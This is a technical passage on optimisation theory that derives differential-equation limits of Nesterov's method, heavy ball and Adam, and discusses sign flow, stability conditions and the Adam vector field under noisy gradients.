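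θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁) − s∇f(θₖ) − βs(∇f(θₖ) − ∇f(θₖ₋₁)).

Without the last term, which they call the gradient correction, this is the heavy ball method. The correction contains the difference between two consecutive gradients, which is about hHθ′, where H is the Hessian. Multiplied by s = h², it is of order h³, while the main gradient term is of order h². It therefore vanishes as h goes to zero, and both methods lead to

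θ″ + 2√μ θ′ + ∇f(θ) = 0.

Yet the two methods behave differently. When Shi and colleagues ran both on the quadratic 0.005x² + y², the heavy ball method oscillated strongly throughout, while the loss under Nesterov's method fell steadily after about 50 steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a shared limiting equation cannot distinguish algorithms that converge at different rates in discrete time.

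Shi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the terms of order √s when taking the limit. The result for Nesterov's method is what they call a high-resolution equation:

θ″ + 2√μ θ′ + √s Hθ′ + (1 + √(μs))∇f(θ) = 0.

The heavy ball method has the same equation as Nesterov's method, but without the term √s Hθ′. In a direction of curvature λ, that term raises the friction coefficient from 2√μ to 2√μ + √s λ, so it mainly damps motion in high-curvature directions, where oscillation is the problem.

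The effect can be calculated for their quadratic, which has curvatures of 0.01 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.25, the basic equation predicts that the size of oscillations in the steep direction is multiplied by 0.951 at each step under either method. That is correct for heavy ball, but the true factor for Nesterov's method is 0.673. The high-resolution equation predicts 0.741, which is much closer. In the shallow direction, both methods shrink the error by about 5% per step, so on this loss they have nearly the same long-run speed and differ mainly in how long the oscillations last.

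For general strongly convex losses, Shi and colleagues prove that the loss decays as exp(−√μ t/4) along both high-resolution equations, so both have the same guarantee in continuous time. The proven rates differ in discrete time because the proof for Nesterov's method allows a learning rate of 1/(4L), while the proof for heavy ball requires μ/(16L²). When L/μ is 100, the resulting bounds shrink by a factor of e every 120 steps for Nesterov's method and every 1,600 steps for heavy ball.

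Heavy ball needs a small learning rate to control a term of order s‖∇f‖² left over in the discrete energy argument. In Nesterov's method, the gradient correction cancels this term. *Acceleration via Symplectic Discretization of High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2019) has the same learning-rate requirement, up to a constant, for strict forward Euler and semi-implicit Euler on the heavy ball equation, but proves its result for backward Euler at a learning rate of 1/L.

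This bound is only an upper limit on the heavy ball method's error, and on quadratics the method tolerates far larger learning rates, such as Polyak's. But large learning rates are not safe in general. Shi and colleagues cite work showing that heavy ball can fail to converge even on a strongly convex loss. The evidence for the role of Hessian damping is stronger, because Hessian damping explains the missing oscillations and supplies the term the proof needs. *Acceleration via Perturbations on Low-resolution Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) notes that other work derived the same kind of term from Newton's method, which uses second derivatives directly.

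### Speeding up the clock

Nesterov's equation has a rate of 1/t² and gradient flow has a rate of 1/t, so it is tempting to look for an equation with a still better rate and turn that into a faster algorithm. Better rates are easy to find. If θ(t) solves Nesterov's equation, define Y(t) = θ(τ(t)) for some increasing function τ. The new curve visits the same points in the same order, but on a different timetable. Its loss bound is 2‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/τ(t)², so τ(t) = t² gives a rate of 1/t⁴, and the chain rule gives the equation that Y satisfies:

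Y″ + (5/t)Y′ + 4t²∇f(Y) = 0.

Wibisono and colleagues prove that a family of accelerated equations is closed under such changes of the time variable. Setting τ(t) = t^(p/2) gives a convergence rate of 1/tᵖ for any positive p, and other members of the family converge exponentially.

Su and colleagues, citing Nesterov, note that no discrete method that uses only gradients at successive iterates can guarantee a convergence rate better than 1/k² for smooth convex losses. The hard cases are losses that link parameters in a long chain, so that each new gradient gives information about only one more parameter.

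Orvieto and colleagues give a simple example of how the speed-up disappears. The equation θ′ = −t∇f(θ) is gradient flow on a faster clock, and for convex losses it has a rate of 1/t², like Nesterov's. Its Euler steps are

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h²k∇f(θₖ),

which is gradient descent with a growing learning rate. To stay below the stability threshold up to step K, h² must be at most 2/(LK). The elapsed time T = Kh then satisfies T² ≤ 2K/L, and a bound proportional to 1/T² can be no smaller than a multiple of L/K. That is the ordinary 1/k rate of gradient descent. So two equations with the same continuous rate can need very different numbers of steps.

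Speeding up Nesterov's equation fails for the same reason. A clock τ(t) multiplies the curvature in the equation by τ′(t)². Once the friction is small, semi-implicit Euler is stable only if hτ′(t) is below about 2/√L. But each step advances the original clock by hτ′(t), so after K steps that clock reads at most about 2K/√L, whatever the choice of τ, and the bound is still of order L/K².

Wibisono and colleagues saw this instability in practice when they discretised their family with a simple combination of forward and backward Euler. Even on a two-dimensional quadratic, the iterates approached the minimum, oscillated around it, and then diverged. *On Symplectic Optimization* (2018) cites the same difficulty as a reason to try symplectic integrators, which are designed for mechanical equations.

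Wibisono and colleagues found a discretisation with a matching rate of 1/kᵖ, but each step minimises a Taylor approximation of the loss that includes derivatives up to order p − 1, so p = 3 requires the Hessian as well as the gradient. Wibisono and Wilson (2015) write in *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* that this takes significant computation and increasingly restrictive smoothness assumptions. Wibisono and colleagues left open how the equations with exponential rates relate to discrete algorithms.

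## Adam as one member of a family of differential equations

The momentum equations follow two quantities, the position θ and a velocity. Adam needs a third, the running average v of the squared gradient, because it rescales each coordinate of the velocity separately. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau put all of these rules into one system:

θ′ = −m/√(v + ε)

m′ = h(t)∇f(θ) − r(t)m

v′ = p(t)(∇f(θ))² − q(t)v.

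The square, the square root and the division act on each coordinate separately. The coefficients h, r, p and q are functions of time, and each choice of them gives a different rule. The symbol h no longer means the time step, as it did in the momentum equations. It now sets how strongly the current gradient feeds into m, while r sets how quickly m decays without new gradients. Similarly, p sets how strongly the squared gradient feeds into v, and q sets how quickly v decays. All four functions must be continuously differentiable for t > 0, and they can never be negative or increase. If p and q are zero, v stays constant and the system describes a momentum method.

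If the coefficients are constant and the gradient does not change, m settles at (h/r)∇f and v at (p/q)(∇f)², so m is a true average only if h = r, and v only if p = q. Unequal constants add little, because rescaling m and v makes them equal and changes the learning rate and ε. *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer* (2025) uses this kind of rescaling to recover Adam's averages from a system that resembles a mechanical one, as a step towards a method for drawing samples from a probability distribution.

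With tₖ = ks, Belotto da Silva and Gazeau discretise the system as

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − s mₖ/√(vₖ + ε)

mₖ₊₁ = mₖ + s[h(tₖ₊₁)∇f(θₖ₊₁) − r(tₖ₊₁)mₖ]

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + s[p(tₖ₊₁)(∇f(θₖ₊₁))² − q(tₖ₊₁)vₖ].

### From Adam's update to the Adam equation

The system does not include Adam's divisions by 1 − β₁ᵏ and 1 − β₂ᵏ, so the corrected averages need their own update. Wang and Ning's identity gives one, where the newest gradient enters m̂ₖ with weight (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵏ). This weight is 1 at the first step, so the initial value of zero has no effect and m̂₁ equals the first gradient. The same holds for v̂, with β₂ in place of β₁ and squared gradients in place of gradients. From here on, m and v denote the corrected averages.

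Now set h = r in the discretised system. The second line becomes a running average too, with weight s·h(t) on the newest gradient. To match Adam, h must satisfy

s·h(ks) = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵏ).

The right-hand side depends on the step count k, whereas h has to be a function of time. Writing β₁ = exp(−s/α₁) solves this, because β₁ᵏ is then exp(−ks/α₁), or exp(−t/α₁). Dividing by s gives the coefficient, but it still contains the step size. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau replace that s with a separate positive constant λ (not a curvature here), so that they can state the equation before choosing a step. With cᵢ for the function they call g, the coefficients are

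cᵢ(t) = (1 − exp(−λ/αᵢ)) / (λ(1 − exp(−t/αᵢ))), i = 1, 2.

Setting h = r = c₁ and p = q = c₂ produces the Adam equation:

θ′ = −m/√(v + ε)

m′ = c₁(t)(∇f(θ) − m)

v′ = c₂(t)((∇f(θ))² − v).

Setting λ = s and βᵢ = exp(−s/αᵢ) recovers Adam's weights. The paper's derivation is more reliable than the summary tables in its journal and preprint versions, which misprint some coefficients, for example as exp(−λα) instead of exp(−λ/α).

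### Time constants at the default settings

Solving βᵢ = exp(−s/αᵢ) for the time constant gives αᵢ = −s/ln βᵢ. At s = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, α₁ is about 0.0095 (9.5 steps) and α₂ is about 1.0 (1,000 steps). Over one time constant, the weight on an old gradient falls to about 37% of its earlier value. The half-lives are about 7 steps for m and 693 steps for v.

Early in training the time constants matter much less, because the bias correction gives recent gradients far more weight than they will have later:

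| Step | Weight of newest gradient in m | Weight of newest squared gradient in v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.0016 |
| Long run | 0.100 | 0.0010 |

For the first hundred steps or so, the weight in v is close to 1/k, which is the weight in an ordinary mean of k numbers. The same is true of m, but only for the first few steps. The equation behaves in the same way. When t is much smaller than αᵢ, cᵢ(t) is close to 1/t, and the solution of m′ = (∇f − m)/t is the plain average of the gradient since time zero,

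m(t) = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ ∇f(θ(u)) du.

The exponential fading begins to show only once t is comparable to αᵢ.

Since |m|/√v is usually at most about 1, a parameter moves at most about one unit per unit of time. At the default settings, v therefore averages squared gradients over a period in which a parameter may move by as much as 1, while m averages gradients over only about the last hundredth of that period.

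### The start at t = 0

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ go to infinity as t goes to zero. The standard theorem on existence and uniqueness does not cover such a pole, and it restricts where the curve can begin. Take a constant gradient b. The equation m′ = (b − m)/t has the solutions

m(t) = b + C/t,

which blow up at t = 0 unless C = 0. The only start that works is m = b. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau illustrate the difficulty with θ′ = Lθ/t, whose solutions are multiples of t^L. It has no solution from a nonzero starting value. From zero it has exactly one if L is negative and infinitely many if L is positive. With constant b, the gap m − b in the Adam equation obeys this example with L = −1, the harmless case.

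Their general condition is that m must start at ∇f(θ₀) times the limit of h/r as t goes to zero, and v at (∇f(θ₀))² times the limit of p/q. For Adam both ratios are 1, so the curve has to begin with

m = ∇f(θ₀) and v = (∇f(θ₀))².

These are also the corrected averages after Adam's first gradient. For Nesterov's equation, h/r = t/3, which goes to zero as t does, so the same condition gives m = 0 and the ball starts at rest.

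The initial velocity of the Adam equation is −∇f/√((∇f)² + ε), which is very nearly minus the sign of the gradient. For the earlier stiff loss ½(100x² + y²), starting from x = y = 1, gradient flow has initial velocities of −100 in x and −1 in y, while the Adam equation starts at about −1 in both. A coordinate whose gradient is exactly zero does not move at first.

To prove that a unique solution exists from t = 0, Belotto da Silva and Gazeau hold each coefficient constant until a small time δ, at the value it takes at δ. This removes the pole, and they show that the resulting curves converge to a solution as δ shrinks. The proof requires 2r to be at least q near t = 0, which holds for Adam if β₁ is at least 0.21.

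They also prove that the solution exists for all later times, even if the loss has no lower bound. This is not always true of gradient flow, which on the loss −θ⁴/4 obeys θ′ = θ³ and reaches infinity at t = 0.5 if it starts from θ = 1. Solutions of the Adam equation cannot reach infinity in finite time, because a growing gradient increases the denominator as well as the numerator. At the default settings, their estimate gives an upper limit of about 7 for the speed of each parameter. A parameter approaches this limit only if its gradient grows by about 10% at every step, so that m reflects the recent, large gradients while v still mostly reflects the old ones.

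### Other rules in the family

Different coefficients give the following rules. All of them use time step s, so the learning rate for the two momentum methods is s², as in the previous section.

| Rule | h | r | p | q | Link to the discrete rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | c₁(t) | c₁(t) | c₂(t) | c₂(t) | βᵢ = exp(−s/αᵢ), λ = s |
| Adam without bias correction | 1/α₁ | 1/α₁ | 1/α₂ | 1/α₂ | βᵢ = 1 − s/αᵢ |
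| AdaFom | c₁(t) | c₁(t) | 1/t | 1/t | β₁ = exp(−s/α₁), λ = s |
| Heavy ball | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | β = 1 − sγ |
| Nesterov | 1 | 3/t | 0 | 0 | Same limit as s → 0 |

Without bias correction the coefficients are constant, so there is no pole and m and v can start anywhere. The usual start at zero has a lasting effect on where the parameters end up. With a constant gradient, the speed is

(1 − exp(−t/α₁)) / √(1 − exp(−t/α₂)),

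ignoring ε. At the default settings it climbs to more than 6 within about a dozen steps and takes a few thousand steps to return to 1. Integrating the excess over 1 shows that the parameter ends up 1.2 units further along than with bias correction. That is as far as corrected Adam travels in 1,200 steps.

AdaFom is a variant of Adam that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019. Its v is the mean of all squared gradients so far, so the newest one has a weight of 1/k. Bias-corrected Adam becomes AdaFom as β₂ approaches 1, because its weight on the newest squared gradient, (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₂ᵏ), then tends to 1/k. At the default β₂, the two rules therefore have almost the same v for the first hundred steps. Their values differ more later, as Adam gives older gradients less weight than recent ones.

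For the momentum methods, v is fixed at 1 and ε at 0, and m is minus the velocity. The scheme then reduces exactly to the heavy ball method, but it matches Nesterov's method less closely. For Nesterov's method, the scheme multiplies the old m by 1 − 3/(k + 1), which is −2 at k = 0, −½ at k = 1 and zero at k = 2. The −2 has no effect because m starts at zero, but the −½ reverses the momentum. The scheme also evaluates the gradient at θ, whereas Nesterov's method evaluates it slightly ahead of θ. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau rely on the result of Su and colleagues that Nesterov's steps converge to the same curve.

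Two well-known adaptive rules have no momentum. RMSProp divides the current gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and AdaGrad divides it by the square root of their sum. No finite h and r can force m to equal the current gradient at all times, so these rules need a simpler system of their own:

θ′ = −∇f(θ)/√(v + ε)

v′ = p(t)(∇f(θ))² − q(t)v.

For RMSProp, p = q = 1/α with β = 1 − s/α. For AdaGrad, p = 1 and q = 0, but the link between step and time is unusual. AdaGrad's sum G grows by a full squared gradient at every step, however small the learning rate s. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau therefore define v = s²G, which turns AdaGrad's update into

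θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − s²∇f(θₖ)/√vₖ

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + s²(∇f(θₖ₊₁))².

AdaGrad's time step is s², the square of the learning rate, whereas heavy ball's is the square root of the learning rate. Halving AdaGrad's learning rate therefore quadruples the number of steps needed to cover the same stretch of the curve. The s² time step can be checked with a constant gradient, for which the equation moves the parameter by 2√t in time t. AdaGrad's first k steps, s, s/√2, s/√3, …, add up to about 2s√k, which is 2√t if t = ks².

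In *Generalized AdaGrad (G-AdaGrad) and Adam*, Chakrabarti and Chopra (2021) study the AdaGrad equation with the square root replaced by any power between 0 and 1. They equate the learning rate with the time step, but when that power is 1/2, the same rescaling shows that AdaGrad's learning rate is the square root of their time step.

The Adam equation also has uses beyond ordinary training. *AdamFlow* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends Adam from lists of parameters to probability distributions and applies the extended method to aligning three-dimensional surface models of organs.

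### In what sense Adam is Euler's method

The scheme that Belotto da Silva and Gazeau call forward Euler is staggered, like the one for heavy ball, because it updates m and v with the gradient at the new θ.

*Improving the Adaptive Moment Estimation (ADAM) stochastic optimizer through an Implicit-Explicit (IMEX)* (2024) gives Adam's discretisation a more exact name, implicit-explicit (IMEX) Euler. It treats m and v as one group of variables and θ and t as another. An explicit Euler step updates m and v from the gradient at the current θ, and an implicit Euler step then updates θ using the new m and v. Implicit steps usually require solving an equation, but this one does not because the velocity of θ depends only on m, v and t. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau's scheme uses the same cycle of updates but starts at a different point in the cycle.

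Chakrabarti and Chopra do use strict forward Euler. Their Adam equation keeps m and v as raw averages with constant coefficients and puts the bias correction in a separate time-dependent factor on the velocity of θ. The equation starts at t = 1, which avoids that factor's singularity at t = 0. In their discretisation, the step in θ uses averages that do not yet include the gradient at the current point. They identify the result with Adam, but each gradient affects the parameters one step later than in Adam.

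That delay makes a large difference to stability. Consider a quadratic loss, hold v constant, and let P be the curvature divided by √v. A short calculation with the two-step recursion for θ shows that Adam's order of updates is stable if

sP < 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

which is 38 at β₁ = 0.9. With strict forward Euler the condition is sP < 1, whatever the value of β₁. Both schemes nevertheless follow the same equation as s goes to zero.

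Chakrabarti and Chopra also require m and v to adjust at rates below 1 per unit of time, where β = 1 − s × rate. At s = 0.001, a β₁ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of 100, so their convergence theorem, as stated, does not cover the default settings.

Even with the staggered order, the discretised system does not match Adam exactly. Its update for m₁ uses the coefficient at t₁ = s, which gives the new gradient a weight of 1. Adam has already used its first gradient by then, and gives the second a weight of only 0.526. The scheme therefore discards the first gradient after one step, and from then on it is exactly Adam started afresh from θ₁.

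Belotto da Silva and Gazeau describe this difference as small, and it usually is. But suppose that a parameter's first gradient is ten times as large as each of the next ten, which are all equal. At the eleventh step, Adam moves the parameter by 0.46s because v still contains the large first value, while the scheme moves it by s. Starting at t = s instead of t = 0 removes the difference, because it shifts every coefficient by one step.

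The position of ε also matters. Adam divides by √v + ε, and the equation divides by √(v + ε). When v is zero, the first denominator is ε and the second is √ε, so the default ε of 10⁻⁸ acts like 10⁻⁴ in the equation. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau write that the change does not affect the algorithm's behaviour, which is right for large gradients. But if a parameter's gradient stays at 10⁻⁵, Adam's steps are 0.999 times the learning rate s, and the modified rule's are about 0.1 times s. Replacing ε with ε² inside the root (10⁻¹⁶ for the default) makes the denominators equal when v is zero and keeps them within a factor of √2 of each other otherwise.

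One mathematical reason to prefer the modified form is that √(v + ε) is smooth for every v ≥ 0. Adam's original denominator is not Lipschitz at v = 0, because the slope of √v is infinite there.

Finally, setting λ = s makes the equation itself depend on the step size. In the long run c₁ tends to (1 − β₁)/s, or 100 at the default settings. Letting λ go to zero with α₁ fixed gives 1/α₁, or 105.4. The relative difference is about s/(2αᵢ), which is 5% for m and 0.05% for v. It disappears as s shrinks with the time constants fixed, and the coefficients tend to

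cᵢ(t) = 1/(αᵢ(1 − exp(−t/αᵢ))).

This equation does not change with s. One can instead fix λ at 0.001 and solve the resulting equation with smaller steps, but then only the run with s = 0.001 is Adam with βᵢ = exp(−s/αᵢ).

### The error over a finite time

In the preprint of their paper, Belotto da Silva and Gazeau prove that their scheme converges at first order. Stack θ, m and v into one vector x, and start both the scheme and the curve from the same values at a time t₀ > 0. For a loss with continuous second derivatives and a system in which p is not identically zero, the theorem gives

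‖xₖ − x(tₖ)‖ ≤ Cs

at every step up to a chosen final time T. The constant C depends on T and on the set of starting values, but not on s.

The proof follows the standard argument for Euler's method, with one extra stage. The velocity in the Adam equation contains the squared gradient, which is not globally Lipschitz even when the loss is θ²/2. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau therefore first show that both the steps and the curve stay inside a bounded region up to time T, whatever the step size. The standard argument then applies inside this region and gives an error bound with the usual factor exp(AT) − 1, where the constant A depends on T, ε and the starting values.

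The exponential makes the bound useless at the default settings. In the proof, A is at least as large as the coefficient r, which is about 100 for Adam. Over one unit of time, or 1,000 steps, the exponential factor is therefore at least e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³. Much of its size comes from the method of proof. Each update multiplies an existing error in m by 1 − sr, or 0.9, but the proof bounds this factor by 1 + sr, or 1.1. A proof that used the factor 0.9 would give a tighter bound on the error in m, but it would still have to control the errors in θ, which have no built-in decay.

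The fixed positive start time excludes the beginning of training. The coefficients and their derivatives grow without bound near t = 0, and so do the constants in the proof. Adam first updates its averages at a time of order s, which approaches t = 0 as s shrinks. The theorem thus applies to a run from, say, t₀ = 0.1 onward, after 100 steps at the default learning rate, and does not give a rate for the earlier steps.

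### The same equation as a memory integral

The equations for m and v are linear in m and v, so one can solve them in terms of the gradient's history. With the step-independent coefficients, the solution for m is

m(t) = [1/(1 − exp(−t/α₁))] ∫₀ᵗ (1/α₁) exp(−(t − u)/α₁) ∇f(θ(u)) du.

The integral is the raw running average, and the factor in front is the continuous-time bias correction. The formula for v has α₂ in place of α₁ and the squared gradient in place of the gradient. Substituting both into the equation for θ gives a single integro-differential equation, in which the velocity of θ depends on its whole past path.

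Heredia (2024), in *Modeling AdaGrad, RMSProp, and Adam with Integro-Differential Equations*, takes this form as the starting point. The function that weights past gradients, called the kernel, distinguishes the rules. For RMSProp and Adam it is

K(t) = [(1 − β)/s] exp(−(1 − β)t/s),

with β₁ for m and β₂ for v. For AdaGrad it is the constant 1/s, because the weight on old gradients never fades. That constant grows as s shrinks, so on the clock t = ks AdaGrad has no fixed limiting equation with any movement left in it, and the clock ks² is the one that works.

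For Adam, the integral form contains the same information as the ordinary differential equations, although Heredia presents it as capturing memory effects that they miss. Differentiating the integral for m gives back m′ = [(1 − β₁)/s](∇f − m), and Heredia's proof derives the corresponding equation for v as an intermediate step. The variables m and v hold everything about the past that affects the future path. The integral is still a convenient way to see how much each old gradient counts.

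Two details differ. First, Heredia evaluates the averages at time t + s instead of t, because Adam's step from θₖ to θₖ₊₁ uses averages that include the newest gradient. This avoids the undefined ratio 0/0 at t = 0, but makes the velocity at time t depend on the path up to t + s, slightly in the future. Second, the kernel fades at the rate (1 − β₁)/s = 100, while the bias correction uses powers of β₁, which fade at 105.4. With a constant gradient, the corrected m is therefore about 5% too small at the first evaluation, but this error soon disappears.

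Heredia makes a bigger change by replacing Adam's separate v for each parameter with a single v for all of them, built from the squared length of the whole gradient. On the stiff loss ½(100x² + y²), starting from x = y = 1, Adam moves both coordinates at a speed of 1. With a shared v, x still moves at a speed of about 1, but y moves at only 0.01, so the rule loses the per-parameter scaling that sets Adam apart from momentum. Heredia reports strong agreement between the integral equations and the discrete algorithms on the losses (θ − 4)² and ¼(θ² − 1)². Each of these losses has only one parameter, so testing on them cannot show the difference between a shared v and a separate one. The later *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* keeps the next term in the expansion of θ(t + s), which makes the equation second-order, and again uses a shared v.

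## Two different small-step limits of Adam

The Adam equation comes from shrinking the step size s while keeping the time constants α₁ and α₂ fixed, which moves β₁ and β₂ towards 1. Wang and Ning call this "finite-memory scaling", so we can call its result the finite-memory limit.

In practice, people usually lower the learning rate without changing β₁ and β₂. If s goes to zero with β₁ and β₂ fixed, the elapsed time covered by the averages m and v also shrinks to zero, and Adam converges to a different equation, the fixed-β limit.

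### The finite-memory limit with noisy gradients

Barakat and Bianchi (2018), in *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the Adam Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that Adam converges to the finite-memory equation even when each gradient comes from a random batch. Write g for such a gradient. In each coordinate it has mean ∇f and some variance σ², so the mean of its square is (∇f)² + σ². The limit is the Adam equation with this mean square driving v:

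θ′ = −m/(√v + ε)

m′ = c₁(t)(∇f(θ) − m)

v′ = c₂(t)((∇f(θ))² + σ²(θ) − v).

The noise drops out of m because, as s shrinks, any short stretch of time contains more steps, and positive and negative errors cancel. Noise still slows Adam down because the errors are squared in v, which makes them all positive, so they can't cancel there. The initial velocity is −∇f/(√((∇f)² + σ²) + ε), so a parameter whose gradient noise is ten times its mean gradient starts at a speed of about 0.1, instead of 1 without noise.

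Both θ and the uncorrected averages converge in probability over any bounded time interval, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

It also requires that α₁ be at most 4α₂, which the default settings easily satisfy, and that the mean squared gradient be positive in every coordinate at every θ. The second condition rules out exact gradients, which vanish at a minimum, and models that fit every training example perfectly. *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Ma, Wu and E, 2020) states the corresponding result for exact gradients.

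### Fixed β and exact gradients: sign flow

Now keep β₁ and β₂ fixed and use exact gradients. At the default settings, no parameter can move more than about 7.3s in one step, so over the last K steps θ has moved by at most 7.3Ks in each coordinate. For any fixed K this goes to zero with s, and so does the change in the gradient. Gradients older than K steps carry little weight if K is large. After the first few steps, m is therefore close to the current gradient and v to its square, and the limit is

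θ′ = −∇f/(|∇f| + ε),

with the absolute value and the division acting on each coordinate separately. Where the gradient is much larger than ε, this is sign flow:

θ′ = −sign(∇f).

Every coordinate moves at unit speed, however steep the loss. On the stiff loss ½(100x² + y²), starting from x = y = 1, both coordinates reach zero at t = 1, even though their curvatures are 100 and 1.

Ma and colleagues prove convergence to the equation with ε over any fixed time T, for gradients that are bounded and have Lipschitz constant L. Their error bound grows exponentially in LT/ε. With L = T = 1 and the default ε, LT/ε is 100 million, so the bound is too large to be useful at practical step sizes. They also tested finite step sizes by training a small network on two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Early in training, with small learning rates, the loss curves of Adam and RMSProp were close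 to that of sign descent, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient.

They use sign flow to explain why Adam's loss falls so fast at first. Suppose that the squared length of the gradient is at least μ(f − f*), where f* is the minimum loss. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Along sign flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is at least the gradient's length. Hence

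d(f − f*)/dt ≤ −√(μ(f − f*)),

and the loss reaches its minimum by time 2√((f(θ₀) − f*)/μ). Gradient flow under the same condition only guarantees exponential decay, which never quite arrives.

For the loss cθ², this time bound is |θ₀|, exactly the time sign flow takes. Ma and colleagues write that the bound is loose when c is far from 1, but they leave c out of the starting loss. The bound is loose when curvatures differ. For the stiff loss above, it gives 10, while the actual time is 1.

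However, the explanation does not depend on the fixed-β limit, because the finite-memory equation with exact gradients also starts out along sign flow. Ma and colleagues show that the gap between its solution and sign flow grows at most in proportion to t at first. A fast start that resembles sign descent is therefore not evidence for one limit over the other.

### Oscillations and spikes

Sign flow can stop at a minimum, but discrete steps of a fixed size cannot. On the loss θ²/2, Ma and colleagues found that RMSProp ends up jumping between s/2 and −s/2. They attribute this to the denominator. Near a minimum, v becomes very small and the effective step approaches s/ε. RMSProp is stable at a minimum with largest curvature λ only if s is below 2ε/λ, which is 2 × 10⁻⁸ when λ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Momentum with β₁ = 0.9 raises this limit by a factor of 19, but the limit is still far below any learning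 rate in use.

Their experiments with Adam varied the two memory lengths at a learning rate of 0.001, using exact gradients and squared loss. In 1,000 steps on the CIFAR-10 problem, they found three kinds of behaviour:

| β₁ | β₂ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | Falls, with large spikes |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Low, with small, fast oscillations |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | Large, then blows up |

The first row gives the default settings. Those in the last row violate Barakat and Bianchi's condition, since α₁ is about 100 times α₂. They also violate β₁² < β₂, the condition that keeps m/√v bounded. If v discounts past gradients faster than m does, Adam can divide a large old gradient by a small recent one.

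In a wider search on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a network with six hidden layers reached the lowest and most reliable losses when the two memories had similar lengths. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern with a larger image network, ResNet18, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000. The default settings produced large spikes in the loss late in training, while similar memory lengths made it fall smoothly and faster. Two networks trained to solve Poisson equations behaved the same way.

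These results matter most when training must reach a very low loss, as in scientific computing. Ma and colleagues expect less trouble with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because its curvature can fall to zero as training approaches the minimum.

### Fixed β and noisy gradients: the Adam vector field

With noisy gradients and fixed β, shrinking s no longer brings m and v to fixed values. The parameters hardly move within the memory, but each step still draws a new batch, so m and v keep fluctuating. What θ follows is the average of the ratio m/(√v + ε) over these fluctuations. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, call the resulting velocity the Adam vector field:

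A(θ) = −E[ (1 − β₁) Σⱼ β₁ʲgⱼ / (√((1 − β₂) Σⱼ β₂ʲgⱼ²) + ε) ].

The sums run over j = 0, 1, 2, …, and g₀, g₁, g₂, … are independent noisy gradients, all evaluated at the same θ. Without noise, the formula reduces to −∇f/(|∇f| + ε).

The average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, so A(θ) need not vanish where ∇f does. For example, let X be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and take the loss ½E[(θ − X)²]. The loss is smallest at θ = 0.1, the mean of X. At that point the noisy gradient θ − X is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1, so its average is zero.

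If β₁ = 0, β₂ is very close to 0 and we ignore ε, Adam uses only the sign of the latest gradient. At θ = 0.1 it steps down nine times out of ten and up once, so its average velocity is −0.8. θ keeps decreasing to 0, which is the median of X, not its mean.

Longer memories weaken this effect without removing it. A rare, large gradient increases v at the same moment as it enters m, so Adam shrinks it more than it shrinks ordinary gradients. For β₂ close to 1, an expansion of the formula puts the zero of the field at about

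0.1 − 0.4(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂).

At the default settings that is 0.0996, so the error is small even with one example per step. If X were equally likely to be 0 or 1, positive and negative gradients would balance exactly at the minimum, and the error would be zero.

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a quadratic loss whose data take two values and a learning rate that decays to zero slowly enough, Adam converges to the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. For strongly convex losses in general, it proves that as long as Adam stays bounded, its typical distance from the minimum is at most a multiple of (1 − β₂)/M plus a multiple of √s, where M is the batch size. The factor 1 − β₂ applies only when M is large enough.

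The √s term comes from ordinary gradient noise and is usually the larger one. If we ignore constants, the two terms are equal at a learning rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ when M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95. This learning rate is proportional to 1/M², so with a batch of 1,024 it is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Averaging the iterates reduces the noise but does not remove the bias. *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) shows that averaged Adam still converges to a zero of the Adam vector field.

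Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing (2025), in *ODE approximation for the Adam algorithm*, extend the analysis to non-convex losses. They keep β₁ and β₂ fixed, with β₁² < β₂, and let the learning rate decay. They compare Adam with the flow of the Adam vector field, started from Adam's current position, over a fixed stretch of elapsed time. The gap between the two tends to zero in probability as the comparison starts later in the run. So if Adam converges, its limit is a zero of the field. With exact gradients, these zeros are the critical points of the loss, and Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, prove that bounded runs converge to a critical point for networks with analytic activations.

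Noise does less harm when a network can fit every example perfectly, because the noisy gradients are then all zero at the global minima. Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing prove that in this case Adam converges to the global minima if it stays bounded and keeps returning close to them. They assume a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and a large enough batch. The proof requires a batch larger than about 0.1% of the training set at β₂ = 0.999 and about 5% at β₂ = 0.95. This batch condition is only sufficient, so smaller batches may also work.

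### Between the two limits

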